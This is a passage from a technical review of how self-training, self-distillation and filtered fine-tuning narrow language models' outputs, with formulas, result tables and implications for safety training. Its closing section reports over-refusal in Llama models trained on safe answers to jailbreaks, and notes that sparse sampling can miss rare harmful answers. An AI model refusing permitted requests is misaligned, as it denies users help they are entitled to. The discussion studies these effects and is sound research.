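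*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tested that explanation with simple word-prediction models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations of training only on the models' own text, the training data contained a fifth of the original rare words. A calculation based on random sampling from the word frequencies predicted the share of rare words left to within three percentage points at every stage. When 10% of each generation's data was fresh human text, about half of the rare words remained.

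OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, although the same calculation predicted 33%. Le restarted it from its pretrained weights each generation, which probably restored some of the missing words. In an experiment on recent research abstracts, chains of models that carried their weights forward became worse at predicting rare words than chains that restarted. But the chains that carried their weights forward kept far more of the invented facts that the pretrained model had never seen. Restarting therefore seems to protect the original model's variety, but not what the chain learned in earlier rounds.

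These loops had no judge, so mistakes accumulated as variety fell, and the Darwin models ended up writing gibberish. A judge can remove many of the mistakes, so accuracy in a filtered loop can keep rising while the range of answers shrinks. A developer who tracks only accuracy will not notice this.

A filter can slow or speed up the loss, depending on what it selects. When Le kept a random half of OPT-125m's samples, 57% of the rare words survived, about the same as with no filter. Keeping the half to which the model assigned the highest probability left 5%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) summarises earlier theory in which repeated selection optimises a fixed preference and can amplify its biases. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that in mathematics experiments with a reward model as the filter, performance improved and then declined if every round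 used the same amount of data. The decline was less common when the amount increased from round to round.

### Token-by-token self-distillation

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a different method, which narrows the range of answers even in theory. The model writes several answers to a question. A second copy of the model, the teacher, sees one of the correct answers as a demonstration and scores the other answers token by token. This favors common answers because they are more likely to become the demonstration, and because the teacher gives higher probability to answers that resemble it.

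Write $d$ for the demonstration. Seeing it changes the log-probability of an answer $y$ by

$$i(y,d) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x, d)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible result $p^*$ has these odds between two correct answers:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1 \mid x)}{p^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_d[\,i(y_1,d) - i(y_2,d)\,]\big)$$

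Suppose a demonstration of either kind of refusal triples that kind's odds against the other. If flat refusals make up 71% of the demonstrations, their odds rise from 2.4 to 3.8. Repeating the process from the new model raises them to 7.1.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues illustrated the effect with a toy problem in which a model chooses among 100 actions divided into four regions, two of which earn the same reward. Self-distillation put nearly all the probability on whichever good region the model had slightly favoured at the start, however strong the penalty for moving away from the original model. GRPO with such a penalty kept both good regions.

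A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by self-distillation to find routes through graphs did well on ordinary graphs but failed completely on a test that blocked some of the routes. Giving the teacher more varied demonstrations didn't solve this. The experiments with larger models used multiple-choice questions in four scientific subjects.

| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
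| Qwen3 8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, self-distillation, one teacher | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, self-distillation, three teachers | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation, one teacher | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation, three teachers | 68.7% | 75.3% |

In the Qwen3 results, the model trained with GRPO scored 71.9% on pass@1 and 83.6% on pass@16, while the model trained by self-distillation with three teachers scored 73.4% and 78.5%. Robert and Qader misreport these differences as changes over time, writing that self-distillation raised pass@1 and lowered pass@16. Because both models had already been trained, the scores show that self-distillation ended with less coverage than GRPO, but not that it reduced the coverage the model had at the start. The 1.5-point difference in pass@1 is small compared with the variation between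 training runs, but the five-point difference in pass@16 is clearer.

#### What carries over to filtered fine-tuning

Hard filtering does not introduce the bias from demonstrations, because the model sees no demonstration and SFT treats every accepted answer alike. The two methods can also differ in the direction of the KL divergence they minimise. SFT uses the forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which penalises the model for missing answers that are likely under $q$. The reverse direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$, penalises the model little for concentrating on a few safe choices.

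Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, measured the consequences with entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as more tokens become plausible. They proved that once training with the forward direction has converged,

$$H(p_\theta) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

where $H$ is the entropy and all three terms are averages over the training text. A model that can't fit its examples perfectly is therefore less certain than the distribution they came from. Predictions from this result closely matched the behaviour of the open OLMo 2 models. Their entropy still fell during SFT, because the fine-tuning examples were themselves more uniform than ordinary text. SFT on accepted answers should likewise narrow a model mainly when the kept answers are already narrow.

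The most direct test supports this, with complications. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics, either with GRPO or with SFT on the shortest correct answer out of eight. Across 32 attempts per problem, the average number of different final answers rose by 0.56 after SFT and fell by 1.30 after GRPO. Each problem has only one right answer, so the extra answers after SFT were wrong, and single-attempt accuracy fell slightly. Among correct solutions, 51% of three-word sequences were distinct after SFT, compared with 44% after GRPO. This comparison does not show whether SFT narrowed the range of correct solutions relative to the original model.

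The fine-tuned model's answers were more varied, but it scored 3 to 3.5 points below the original on difficult competition problems with up to four attempts. So the lower coverage that Nicolicioiu and colleagues found can't serve as an estimate for hard filtering, but their warning against judging a method by pass@1 alone applies to both.

### Why measures of variety disagree

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the probability of a correct answer, not on how the correct answers differ. Two models that refuse a dangerous request 95% of the time get the same score at every $k$, even if one always uses the same sentence and the other has twenty different explanations. Rath and colleagues found that GRPO and SFT changed the variety of answers in opposite directions, but detected no difference between the two at pass@8 or pass@32.

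Token entropy can overstate how varied a model's answers are, because it rises whenever the model is less certain about the next token, even if the choice is between two synonyms. In the science experiments, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16.

Counting different words can also mislead, because a model's answers can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared successive versions of the 7B Olmo 3. On creative-writing prompts, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

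Some loss of variety is also desirable, since a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer kinds of answer. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring variety among correct answers alone. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 38% of the lost variety on a coding test and 83% on a test of following instructions. For safety, a developer could compare only the acceptable answers before and after training, and count the differences that matter to a user, such as whether a refusal gives a reason or offers safe help.

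### Ways to keep more variety

In token-by-token self-distillation, the choice of divergence matters a great deal. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 on chemistry questions and found that entropy collapsed with the reverse direction. It also collapsed when they updated the teacher at every step. Updating the teacher more slowly prevented this. As long as entropy did not collapse, the settings they tried changed performance by only a few percentage points, though they ran each setting only once. SFT already uses the forward direction, so developers who use hard filtering have more to gain from changing the samples than the divergence.

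Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tried selecting training texts for variety. The score needs no language model and estimates how unpredictable a text of $n$ words is from its repeated phrases:

$$\hat H = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i}$$

Here $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest run of words, starting at position $i$, that has not occurred earlier in the text. Repetition makes these runs longer and lowers the score.

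Mitchell fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on its own long articles for six generations, keeping half of them each time. Keeping the highest-scoring half instead of a random half gave the final model's texts 42% more distinct three-word sequences, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition. Selecting by the model's own uncertainty gave no significant improvement, because after one generation nearly every article had the same uncertainty. The model's score on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 72.9% to about 65% with both filters and with random selection.

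This filter would do little for refusals. It detects repetition within a single long text, and a one-line refusal contains none, even if the same refusal appears sixty times. A developer would have to compare the answers with each other and remove near-duplicates.

Asking the model for different answers from the start has produced larger gains. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model list several approaches to each programming problem and write a solution using each one. They then trained it on the correct solutions without the lists. The table shows results on new problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

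| Training answers | pass@64 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2% |
| Correct answers from 4 ordinary samples per problem | 5.2% |
| Correct answers from 64 ordinary samples per problem | 6.5% |
| Same, at a temperature of 1.5 | 7.9% |
| Correct answers from 4 listed approaches per problem | 17.5% |

Even training only on the incorrect solutions from the listed approaches gave 14.8%. Safety training can't do the same, because its incorrect answers would be harmful.

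*Don't Repeat Yourself* uses a similar idea. It shows the model its earlier solutions to a problem and asks for a different one, then leaves the earlier solutions out of the prompt during training. On three coding benchmarks, this raised pass@100 by 10.8 to 12.5 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.7 to 6.4 points. Training on the same number of ordinary samples changed pass@100 by between −3.4 and +1.8 points. Raising the original model's temperature achieved some of the pass@100 gain, but its correct programs were still more alike than the trained model's.

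Both methods use the prompt to steer sampling, so they could work with a safety judge. A developer might ask for one refusal that explains the danger, one that offers a safe alternative and one that asks about the purpose. However, none of these experiments tested refusals, and more varied samples would probably contain more varied mistakes for the judge to catch.

### What narrowing means for safety

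The clearest warning sign is over-refusal, which researchers measured directly in the Llama models trained on safe answers to jailbreaks. The narrower range of answers is plausibly part of the cause, but the training data also lacked harmless prompts, and the researchers did not separate the two effects.

The claim that stock refusals replace more useful answers is an inference, because none of the safety experiments above measured how many kinds of refusal the model gave before and after training. The best related evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who found that answers from Olmo 3's reasoning version lost 78% of their variety in meaning on prompts about contested values. That model had learned from two other models' answers, so the result shows how far answers to such prompts can narrow after training, but not how self-distillation affects them.

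Researchers have measured the effect on later training only outside safety. Gurung and colleagues continued their programming experiment with reinforcement learning. Models that started from ordinary filtered answers reached a pass@64 of 10.9%, compared with 11.4% from the original model and 16% to 18% for models that started from varied approaches. With a different base model, all the starting points led to similar final results, but the varied ones reached them faster. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that very long fine-tuning left a model with much lower entropy and less to gain from extra attempts. Safety training could have the same problem, because a group of identical refusals gives GRPO no training signal. To avoid this problem in code generation, *MusaCoder* (2026) keeps every program that passes its checks instead of only the fastest.

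Narrowing may also make rare failures harder to find, though this too is an inference. Lowering the rate of harmful answers to a prompt from 1% to 0.01% is an improvement, but an evaluator who drew 64 samples would then almost always see only nearly identical refusals. A service that received the same request a million times would still give about 100 harmful answers. Finding them would take thousands more samples, or tests that push the model away from its usual answer, such as supplying the first words of a harmful answer.
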